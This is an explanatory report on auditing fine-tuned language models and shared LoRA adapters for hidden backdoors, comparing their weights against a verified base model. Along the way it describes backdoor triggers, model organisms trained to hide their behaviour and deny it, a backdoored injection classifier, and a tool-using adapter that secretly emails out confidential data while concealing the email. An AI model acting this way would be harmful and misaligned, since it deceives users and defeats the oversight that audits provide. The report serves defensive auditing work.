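# Auditing fine-tuned and uploaded models with tools that need the base model

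## Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

A language model is a program that continues text, and many of the language models people download started out as copies of another one. Somebody takes a model that a large developer has published, trains it some more on a smaller set of examples, and then uses the result or uploads it for others. The extra training is fine-tuning. The model it started from is the base model, and the result is a fine-tune. (The base model need not be a raw one straight from pretraining. It is whatever the fine-tune started from, often a chat model that has already been through several rounds of training.)

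Fine-tuning can make a model better at medical questions or at writing code. It can also add a behaviour that the download page doesn't mention. An auditor looking for such a behaviour examines the fine-tune and ideally compares it with a reference, normally the base model. Many audit tools work only by comparison, and how much this restricts their use depends on what a fine-tune's file contains.

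### Inside a transformer

Practically all of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay put. A model "with 7 billion parameters" has 7 billion of them, nearly all in large matrices, and a checkpoint is a saved file of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from one particular input to one particular output. They differ from prompt to prompt and exist only while the model runs. So an auditor who has the file can inspect the weights without ever running the suspect, but has to run it to see any activations. (An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies sees neither.)

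For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, typically a few thousand numbers long. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the vector the model first looks up for the token and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Both blocks multiply the residual stream by some matrices to get their input, and multiply their result by another matrix before adding it back. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls the input matrices readers and the output matrices writers. This distinction is useful in an audit because, if a fine-tune makes the model react to an odd phrase, one would expect changes related to the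 phrase to appear in the readers and changes related to the reaction to appear in the writers.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Each matrix $W$ in the base model becomes $W' = W + \Delta W$ in the fine-tune, where the weight difference $\Delta W$ contains as many numbers as $W$. The result is a complete second model, as large on disk as the base model.

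Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). It leaves $W$ frozen and trains only two thin matrices, whose product plays the part of the weight difference:

$$W' = W + sBA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The scaling factor $s$ is a fixed number. In the original version it is $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant the trainer picks before training. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of their models with $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$, so $s = 2$. A later variant uses $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, and some adapters use different values in different layers, so an auditor should take $s$ from the adapter's settings. $B$ starts as all zeros, so before the first training step the fine-tune and the base are the same model. The adapter consists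 of the trained $A$ and $B$ matrices.

Adapters save a lot of storage. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has $4096 \times 16$ numbers in $B$ and $16 \times 4096$ in $A$, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% as many. For a whole model the fraction can be far smaller, because people often adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two attention matrices per layer of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which cut the storage for each version from 350 GB to 35 MB. For the much smaller Llama-2-7B, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives sizes of about 10 MB for a typical adapter and 14 GB for the full model.

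### An adapter file already is the weight difference

Much of what an auditor can do depends on the kind of file the suspect model comes in. An adapter file contains the $A$s and $B$s but not the base model, and Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* explains that loading an adapter requires the base model too. (Hugging Face runs a large public hub for models, and PEFT is its software library for adapters.) A small settings file comes with the adapter and names the base model. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the loading software looks up that name, loads the base model and then adds the adapter. The same software can also switch the adapter off, which leaves the plain base model running.

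Anyone who can use an adapter has its base model, so requiring the base hardly restricts audits of adapters. A tool that uses only the weight difference doesn't even need the base, because the auditor can compute $sBA$ from the adapter and its settings. However, the auditor can't assume that the named base is genuine, because the name is only the uploader's claim.

Hugging Face's *LoRA* documents several options under which $sBA$ is not the whole difference from the base model. DoRA trains a separate set of magnitudes alongside the two matrices. Some adapters also include full retrained copies of certain layers, and the auditor has to subtract the base's version of those layers to find the difference. OLoRA, a way of starting the training, changes the base weights before the first step, so the trained product is no longer the difference from the published base. An auditor should check the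 settings file for these options before relying on $sBA$.

A full checkpoint, by contrast, contains only $W'$, which does not uniquely determine $W$ and $\Delta W$. The auditor has to find the base model, make sure that the matrices correspond one to one, and subtract. Full fine-tunes always come as full checkpoints. Adapters sometimes do too, because their makers can merge them by computing $W + sBA$ once, saving the sum, and discarding the adapter. Hugging Face's reasons for merging are that the merged model runs a bit faster and that some users may not have access to the base. Subtracting the right base from a merged checkpoint gives back $sBA$ up to rounding error.

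### Taking a weight difference apart

A weight difference is still a pile of large matrices, and nobody can read one by looking at its entries. The usual first step is singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of very simple ones, ordered by strength. Here is a small example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

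The matrix on the left takes in two numbers and puts out two. It turns (1, 1) into (3, 9), a vector 6.7 times as long as the input, and stretches no other input direction as much. It turns (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), into (3, −1), which is only 2.2 times as long as the input. These stretching factors, 6.7 and 2.2, are the singular values, and each belongs to one of the two pieces on the right. The first piece's output depends only on the (1, 1) part of an input and always lies along (3, 9), while the second's depends only on the (1, −1) part and always lies along (3, −1). These are the matrix's singular directions, and each piece has one on the input side and one on the output side. The first piece accounts for 90% of the matrix, measured by the sum of squared entries.

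In a real weight difference, the input direction is a pattern that the changed matrix has become sensitive to, and the output direction is what it now produces in response. For a writer, the output direction lies in the residual stream, so an auditor can try to translate it into vocabulary tokens using the final matrix that produces the logits. For a reader, the input direction lies in the residual stream. Flipping the signs of both the input and output directions leaves a piece unchanged, so Petrowitsch and colleagues translate every output direction with both signs.

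The number of pieces is the matrix's rank. The difference from a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 pieces, even in a matrix that could have 4096, whereas a full fine-tune can spread its change over all 4096. Often a few pieces produce most of the effect. On two language tasks, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3 adapters of rank 1 did about as well as larger ones, provided they adapted at least two kinds of attention matrix. When they compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64, the strongest direction was largely the same in both and the others mostly differed, which they took as a sign that the weaker directions were mainly noise from training. These results offer some hope of finding a hidden behaviour among the top few directions, but they come from ordinary tasks and don't guarantee that it will be there.

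### Hidden behaviours and how to score a search for them

A hidden behaviour is something a fine-tune does that its maker hasn't disclosed and that questioning the model doesn't readily reveal. Some hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many replies, while others appear only in specific circumstances. The extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour that occurs only when a particular input, called the trigger, activates it.

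*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities in which the user suggests an answer. Normally the model gives the right capital whatever the user suggests, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Khilar's working backdoors go along with the wrong suggestion nearly every time the trigger is present. Without it, they get about 88% of the questions right, the same as before. Testing the model on ordinary questions would therefore not reveal the backdoor, and nobody is going to try "Quartz ledger:" by chance. A trigger can also be a topic. One of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built starts talking about whales when the prompt is about classical music.

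To test whether an audit tool works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. A model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour is called a model organism. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set used in this report's subject area, with 56 model organisms and 14 different behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation.

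The released model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model, plus the sum of two adapters. The first adapter was trained to put the behaviour in, and the second was then trained to stop the model from confessing it. The weight difference between the released model and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct therefore includes both the behaviour and the concealment.

A tool that appears to find a backdoor in a model organism may only be reacting to other features of the training data. If it flags the trigger phrase, for example, the phrase may just have appeared often in training. A control model helps to tell these cases apart. It is trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, trigger included, but always with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each of their backdoors, and the controls exposed an apparent success as a false alarm. For the LoRA version of a backdoor that makes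 the model comply with harmful requests, comparison with the base model ranked refusal words highly, but those words ranked just as highly for the control. The result showed only that the fine-tuning involved refusals, not that a trigger switches them off. For the whale backdoors, by contrast, no tool ranked whale words highly in the control.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. An early version of Khilar's detector flagged 2 of 6 clean models. After a correction for differences in the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged 0 of 6 and still caught every backdoor. But six is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still flag none of six about 9% of the time.

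Small false positive rates matter most to people who screen many models. If a platform has 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are malicious, a detector that catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 1% will also flag 999 harmless uploads, so about ten in eleven alarms will be false. A 1% rate also means something quite different for a tool that flags whole models than for one that flags individual prompts, so it's worth checking which of these a published rate counts.

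### Why the base model is worth having

Auditors want the base model because fine-tuning changes little, so the difference between the two models is much easier to search than the whole fine-tuned model. The change can be small in size or limited to a few directions. In the small models that Khilar fully fine-tuned on clean data, the norm of the weight difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was only 0.06 to 0.11% of the norm of the base weights. Adapters can make much larger changes. In one GPT-3 attention matrix that Hu and colleagues measured, a rank-4 adapter's difference had a norm of 6.9, or 11% of the original matrix's 62, but it was confined to four of a possible 12,288 directions.

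Those measurements also suggest why it's hard to skip the subtraction. The four strongest directions of the original matrix had a combined norm of 21.7, about three times that of the adapter. An auditor who decomposed the merged matrix without the base model would first find the base model's strongest directions, and couldn't tell from the decomposition which of the others came from the fine-tune.

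Subtracting the base model's weights doesn't remove every trace of the base. Khilar ranked all the vocabulary tokens by how strongly the weight difference acted on them, for each of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The two rankings correlated at +0.78, because fine-tunes of one base tend to amplify the same directions whatever their purpose. Khilar therefore had to compare a suspect model's weight difference with those of several clean fine-tunes of the same base to find what was unique to the suspect model.

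## What a malicious shared adapter can do

An adapter from a public hub can harm the person who downloads it in two ways. The file can contain code that runs on the user's computer when a program loads it. Even a file with no code can contain weights that give the model a hidden behaviour. Scanners for malicious code don't detect hidden behaviour, so an auditor has to check for the two dangers separately.

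### Code that runs on loading

Whether a weights file can run code depends mostly on its format. PyTorch, the library behind most language models, saves weights by default with pickle, a Python format whose files can include instructions that Python runs when it opens them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that attackers can use this to run their own code, and suggests loading models only from trusted people and organisations. A newer format, safetensors, removes this danger by storing only the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged.

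An auditor should still check the rest of the download, because a repository can contain scripts as well as weights, and the loading software can have flaws. *CVE-2026-71281* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw in the adapter library PEFT. Two of PEFT's optional methods for initialising an adapter opened cache files without the safe-loading setting that the library uses elsewhere, so a malicious cache file could run code.

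According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository, and warns visitors if it finds an unsafe file. It also lists the outside code that a pickle file would call, and shows scan results from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. All of these checks look for malicious code or exploitable file formats. Hugging Face's documentation of them describes no test of what a model does when it runs.

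Even for code, a clean result isn't conclusive. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on the hub and no scanner caught it. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan. An alarm isn't conclusive either, because code inside model files isn't always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner: JFrog* notes.

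### Behaviour in the weights

A safetensors file that passes every scan can still contain a backdoor, and inserting one takes little poisoned data. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small chat model, into a classifier for prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack an AI system. A developer might use such a classifier to filter an application's input. The backdoor makes the classifier let through any injection that begins with a certain phrase.

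With 25 poisoned training examples (4.2% of the training set, according to Lelle), the attack succeeded on all 60 injections in the test set. Without the phrase, the adapter classified 95.7% of the 116 test prompts correctly, the same share as an adapter trained on clean data.

These numbers come from a very small model choosing between two options, but the attack also worked on other models. It needed fewer poisoned examples on Qwen 2.5 7B, where 5 gave a 58% success rate, than on the 1.5B model, where even 10 had almost no effect. Results were more mixed on Llama 3.2 1B, where two of three poisoned adapters reached success rates of about 90% or more and the third reached only 30%.

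Lelle also tested how exact the trigger has to be. The phrase cites an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Other RFC citations set off the Qwen 1.5B backdoor 96% of the time, while similar-looking citations of other standards set it off 17% of the time. The Llama model learned a different trigger from the same phrase and reacted to almost any prompt beginning with the word "per". So an auditor may not need the exact trigger, but a generic list of suspicious phrases may contain nothing similar enough to set off the backdoor.

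Task accuracy doesn't always hold up this well. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary backdoors into adapters for three larger models, as a baseline for a different attack. The backdoors worked on at least 94% of the targeted inputs. But for a content-moderation adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score on normal inputs (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 88% to 36%, which a user would surely notice. For a function-calling adapter on Qwen3-4B, it fell only from 99% to 96%. Testing an adapter on its own task will therefore catch some clumsy backdoors, and it takes little enough effort to be worth doing first.

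If a model can use tools, a backdoor can make it take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces a demonstration by originsec in which a 35 MB adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B served as an assistant in a drug laboratory. When a prompt contained confidential research data, the model emailed the data to an outside address and then wrote an ordinary reply that didn't mention the email. When asked to email a colleague about a meeting, it sent only that email.

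Red Hat's demonstration is weak evidence about how reliable the backdoor is. Red Hat reports only four prompts, used a dummy email tool that wrote to a local file, and sells products meant to stop such attacks. The demonstration does show that an auditor has to record a model's tool calls as well as its replies. The trigger is a topic, as in the whale model, so there is no phrase to search for.

Lelle sets out what the auditor of a shared adapter has to work with. The auditor has the adapter, the base model and a description of the task, and can run any input. The training data, the trigger and the behaviour it sets off are all unknown. The attacker controls everything about the adapter but can't change the base model, whose files the auditor can check against published hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents). If that check succeeds, anything malicious in the weights must be in the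 adapter, and some detectors accordingly read the adapter's weights and nothing else. (Someone who openly offers a checkpoint with its refusals removed poses a different problem, since the behaviour isn't hidden.)

### How adapters spread

A complete language model from an unknown maker rarely attracts many users. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are more willing to try an adapter nobody has vouched for, because it gives them a customised model with little effort. Adapters' small file sizes fit this argument. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a census of public adapters in which the median file for base models with 8 billion parameters was 160 MiB, about 1% of the size of such a model at 16 bits per weight. A user who already has the base model can download an adapter in about a minute, switch it on, and delete it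 if it doesn't work well.

There are many shared adapters to try. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands on Hugging Face's hub. An exact current total is harder to find. Kliukovkin cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories, and on 24 November 2026 counted 8,530 for just seven widely used base models.

Downloads are much more concentrated than uploads. Among the 7,051 adapters whose settings Kliukovkin could read, the top 1% received 30% of the previous month's downloads and the top 10% received 51%. A hub could therefore cover half of these downloads by auditing about 700 adapters. That would be a sensible place to start, though it wouldn't help a company that picks an obscure adapter for a specialised job. The hub also can't tell from download counts which adapters people use.

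Adapters for image generators can reach far larger audiences. According to *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), popular ones on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, get hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads, and such sites generally don't audit adapters for backdoors.

Systems that serve adapters also do little to check them. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 research systems for running many adapters on one shared base model and found none that deals with whether to admit an untrusted adapter. Some serving software can load new adapters while it is running. Red Hat warns that in vLLM, a popular serving program, this option lets anyone who can reach the server's interface add an adapter, which is why it is off by default. An operator who enables it can't be sure that the adapter in use is the one the auditor tested.

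### Testing the combination that will run

An adapter's behaviour depends on the other adapters and the copy of the base model it runs with. Adapters that each pass an audit alone can be harmful when combined. Li and colleagues showed that an adapter can pass an audit on the full-precision base and still misbehave on a compressed copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

Combining adapters can damage a model even without an attacker. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) took four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had each passed some basic checks, and added all four weight differences to the base. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, dropped from 62.8% to 44.5%. When each difference was halved, the score was 56.1%. Some of the adapters also lowered scores on their own, so merging doesn't explain the whole drop, but the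 scale clearly mattered.

The version of the base matters too, and uploads often get it wrong. Aharon and colleagues checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters to see whether the settings named exactly the expected base and whether the adapter changed the weights enough to have any effect. Only 7.5% passed, though the way they searched for adapters probably made mismatches look more common than they are. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 was actually for Llama 3, and another changed the weights so little that it did practically nothing. These look like ordinary carelessness. Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter can pass both checks and still have a backdoor.

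Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive when its adapter is merged with useful ones, and that the merged adapter can also keep the useful skills. An auditor who approves a merged adapter because it contains reputable adapters may overlook one without a good reputation.

Auditors should therefore test the exact combination that will be deployed, with the same version of the base, the same compression, and the same adapters at the same scale. Any merging should happen at the same point as in deployment, since Li and colleagues got quite different results when they merged an adapter into the base before compressing it. Red Hat's advice to refer to an adapter by the hash of its file helps, because the file behind a name on a hub can change. If any part of the combination changes, the auditor has to repeat the test.

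Li and colleagues propose a paired audit for compression. The auditor prepares test inputs with known correct answers, groups them by answer, and runs the same adapter on both the full-precision base and the compressed one. The combination fails if, in any group, the share of answers that were right on the full-precision base but wrong on the compressed one exceeds a set tolerance.

They tried this on three adapters, for content moderation, financial sentiment and function calling, with five compression methods each. The audit caught the malicious version 100% of the time in 14 of the 15 cases and 99% in the other. The false positive rate was zero in 13 cases. In the other two, which both used a compression method called AWQ, it was 4% for the financial adapter and 1% for the function-calling one.

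Each of those rates comes from auditing one harmless adapter 100 times with different batches of test inputs, so it measures how often an unlucky batch causes a false alarm, not what share of a hub's harmless adapters would fail. Three adapters are far too few to estimate that share.

The tolerances were also generous. For the financial and function-calling adapters, up to half of the answers in a group could go wrong before the audit flagged the adapter, so one that corrupted a third of them would pass. A much stricter limit might not be practical, because compression itself does damage. Under AWQ, the F1 score of the harmless financial adapter fell from 96% to 79%.

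The paired audit also counts only new errors, so it misses a backdoor that gives the same wrong answers on both bases. The auditor still needs the other tests.

### What has turned up on public hubs

All the backdoors in weights described so far come from laboratory experiments. Most of the attacks that security researchers have reported from public hubs instead run malicious code on the user's computer.

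The best-documented recent case involved a malicious loading script, not an adapter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its description almost word for word, and included a script that fetched password-stealing software onto Windows machines. By the time Hugging Face removed it in May 2026, it had over 200,000 downloads according to HiddenLayer, a security company, and 244,000 according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026). The CSO Online article relies on HiddenLayer for the technical findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

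In other cases, the weights file itself carried the malicious code. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* reports that the security firm ReversingLabs found two models with malicious code that the hub's scanners hadn't flagged, although the one the firm examined looked like a trial run. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500.

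One report, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026), does concern adapter files. It describes a Hugging Face repository with two files named as LoRA weights. When opened, they ran commands, collected information about the computer and contacted outside servers. The hub had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Its name included the word "test", so it may have been an experiment. Ali is the only source for this finding and for an earlier one on the same website. The earlier report, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), describes a fake model with 108 downloads that contained no real weights, only code that gave an attacker remote control.

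None of these reports describes an adapter trained to misbehave and planted on a hub for real users, and Verma and Patel's table of past incidents doesn't include one either. But the hubs' scanners couldn't have found such an adapter, and a satisfied user would have had no reason to report it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there aren't any.

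## Settling what access the auditor has and verifying the base model

Before choosing tools, an auditor needs to know how much of the suspect model they can examine and whether they have a trustworthy model to compare it with. The usual terms for access describe only the suspect model, so an auditor can easily overlook the reference model until a tool requires it.

### Access to the suspect and access to a reference

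Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the usual terms for an auditor's access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can send the system any input and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as next-token probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would respond to small changes), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" when the auditor can run any analysis on the developer's computers but can't copy the weights.

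They argue that black-box audits aren't enough, because nobody can try every input and a backdoor is easy to miss. Anyone who has downloaded a model has white-box access to it, so the auditor of a public upload doesn't have to rely on black-box tests alone.

But an auditor can have all the weights of a suspect model and still not have the base model to subtract from it. Another auditor may see only the outputs of a fine-tuned model hosted by someone else, but have a copy of its base because the base is public.

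Some tools that their makers call black-box also need the base model as a reference. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) measure what a suspect model's outputs reveal about its adapter, such as whether it is a LoRA and roughly what rank it has. They don't use the suspect's weights, but they send the same inputs to the suspect and to a local copy of its base, then subtract the base's token scores from the suspect's. In one set of trials on RoBERTa, a small older language model, they identified the right kind of adapter 21 times out of 24, where guessing would get about 6. When a suspect returned only its chosen label, without scores, accuracy fell to chance. So the method needs grey-box access to the suspect and a base that the auditor can run.

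Comparing outputs alone is enough for some purposes. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model's outputs match those of a possible parent more often than expected from unrelated control models.

Crossing the two questions gives six combinations, each with its own tools:

| Access to the suspect | No reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
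| Black-box (text only) | Trying test questions and attack prompts by hand | Counting how often the two models' outputs match |
| Grey-box (token scores as well) | Searching for attack prompts, guided by token probabilities | Subtracting the reference's token scores from the suspect's |
| White-box (weights and activations) | Searching for attack prompts with gradients | Decomposing the weight difference |

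An auditor can compare two models using only the kinds of access available for both. If the suspect model returns only text, the auditor can't compute a weight difference, even with all of the base model's weights.

The reference model also has to be the suspect model's actual base, and a comparison may not reveal a mismatch. Yao and colleagues tried to detect when their local base differed from the one the suspect was built on, and did little better than chance. So the auditor has to establish the base separately before running the comparison.

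### Getting a trustworthy copy of the base

An auditor can start with the uploader's own statement. Uploaders to Hugging Face's hub can name the base on the model's description page, but Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that this is optional and that no mechanism exists to verify it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models on the hub and found that about 60% had no description page or one with no useful information about the base. Many of the other pages named only the original pretrained model and skipped the steps in between. Judging by a sample of 500 pages, at most about one model in five named its actual parent. These figures are from 2024 and may be out of date. Adapters are better documented because the loading software needs the name of a base, though Aharon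 and colleagues' sample suggests that the name is often not quite right.

Even a correct name can lead to the wrong files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deletes its account on the hub, anyone can register the same name and upload different files at the old address. Its researchers did this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still listed, and deployed their substitutes through both. Google now scans for orphaned models every day. Unit 42 recommends pinning each download to a particular commit, a fixed snapshot of the repository, and keeping a copy in trusted storage.

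Pinning ensures that the auditor gets the same files each time, but doesn't show who made them. For that the auditor needs an attested reference, one whose publisher vouches for the exact files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to provide this. The publisher lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the list with a private key. The auditor checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list, which reveals a change to even one weight.

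NVIDIA signs every model version in its NGC catalogue in this way. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, has also worked with Google's Kaggle hub on signing models automatically as their authors upload them. The standard accepts self-signed certificates, which anybody can make, so the auditor has to know beforehand whose signature to expect. An ordinary software inventory can't replace a signature because, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the inventory formats CycloneDX and SPDX can record a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it.

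Compressed models are also difficult to verify because publishers sign the full-precision weights, while many people run a compressed copy that somebody else made. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for such copies. Of the 198 that contained GGUF weights, none recorded enough about how its publisher had made the file for an outsider to reproduce it exactly. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they could reproduce seven of the eight files they tried, so poor record-keeping seems to be a large part of the problem. An auditor who needs a compressed reference can avoid this problem by compressing the signed weights in-house.

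For an adapter, an attested copy of the base is nearly all the auditor needs, since the adapter will run on that copy whatever base its maker used in training. A full checkpoint is harder, because verifying the base's files confirms which model the base is but doesn't show that the checkpoint came from it. Hashing the checkpoint can't show this either, since any change to the weights breaks the match, as *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out.

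### Testing whether the suspect came from it

Comparing the settings and tokenizer quickly rules out many candidate base models. A fine-tune normally has the same layer count, matrix sizes and vocabulary as its base, perhaps with a few added tokens. If the sizes differ, the auditor can't subtract one model's weights from the other's anyway.

A matching architecture proves little, though, because developers often copy a successful design and train it from scratch. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, and nine weren't fine-tunes of Llama 2. A model whose architecture differs from the base's may still derive from it. They also traced the layers of Llama 3.2 3B to particular layers of the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which its developer had cut down to make the smaller model.

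The next step is to compare the model's weights with the base's. After light fine-tuning they are still almost identical, so a simple similarity score is enough, but the score becomes less reliable after heavy training. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one such score for descendants of Llama-2-7B. It was above 0.99 for Vicuna, a chat model with relatively little extra training, but only 0.51 for Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 700 billion tokens.

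Their own method, AttnDiff, gave Llemma 0.99. It is a fingerprint, meaning a set of measurements that should stay much the same when somebody fine-tunes a model and differ between unrelated models. It requires white-box access to both models, and works as follows:

1. The auditor prepares 60 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ by one word that creates a contradiction, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect".
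2. The auditor runs the model on both prompts and records its attention. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head computes how much every token draws on each earlier one, which gives a square matrix.
3. For each head, the auditor subtracts one prompt's matrix from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 3,072 numbers per pair of prompts.
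4. The auditor stacks these rows of numbers into a matrix $F$ for the reference and another, $F'$, for the suspect, and compares the two.

The comparison uses a measure called CKA. After subtracting each column's average from $F$ and $F'$, the auditor computes $K = FF^\top$ and $K' = F'F'^\top$, which contain the similarity between every two rows, and then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KK')}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KK)\,\operatorname{tr}(K'K')}}$$

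where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is high if pairs of prompts that have similar effects in one model also have similar effects in the other. Since $K$ and $K'$ are both 60 by 60 whatever the size of the models, the method works even if somebody has removed some of the suspect's layers. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes on one high-end graphics card.

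Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 36 descendants of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models, with an AUROC of 0.988. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) With the threshold at 0.25, the method caught all 36 descendants but also flagged eight unrelated models. At 0.9, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight descendants. These results are less clean than the scores they give as an example, which are above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. A score above 0.9 is therefore good evidence that two models are related, but a score between 0.25 and 0.9 is inconclusive.

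The auditor should also keep the prompts secret. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to suppress its response to 12 of the 60 pairs, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 on those 12 but stayed at 0.99 on fresh pairs. The attack was short and covered only one pair of models, so a more determined attacker might do better.

Other tests need only the weights. Zhu and colleagues' test relies on the order of the units inside an MLP block, which is arbitrary. Independently trained models order these units differently, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its base's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. It found all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs of models, and it gives exact p-values (the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent).

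An uploader can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that still works after shuffling but doesn't give exact p-values. Thakur and Khoury's score also uses only weights, and shuffling doesn't affect it. In a small case study, the score correctly separated three descendants of Llama 2 from seven unrelated models with the same architecture.

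All of these methods detect shared ancestry, but two fine-tunes of the same base also share ancestry, so finding the exact parent is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) took 22 models with documented parents and ranked up to 19 candidates for each. REEF, an established fingerprint that compares activations, separated the true parents from models of other families with an AUROC of 0.97, but ranked the true parent first in only 15 of the 22 cases. A tool with a high AUROC can therefore still often pick the wrong parent.

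Their own method, BReF, ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases. It gives both models multiple-choice questions, changes the wording or layout in 13 ways, and compares how the probabilities of the four answers shift. This requires only grey-box access. But BReF can only rank the candidates on the auditor's list, so one will come first even if the true parent isn't on it.

An auditor should score the suspect model against the declared base and every other plausible release in the same family, and question the declaration if another release matches better.

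None of these fingerprints shows which of two related models came first, but release dates usually do. Ogawa and colleagues try to infer the order from how well each model predicts known fine-tuning examples, because a model tends to keep what its parent learned. They matched 74% of models to the right parent, compared with 13 to 17% for guessing. But they used the actual training examples and a complete list of the fine-tuning tasks, and the auditor of an anonymous upload is unlikely to have either.

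### When the exact base isn't available

Sometimes the developer never released the base model. For example, a company might fine-tune an internal checkpoint and publish only the fine-tuned model. The company could then run the comparison itself or give an outside auditor de facto white-box access to both models.

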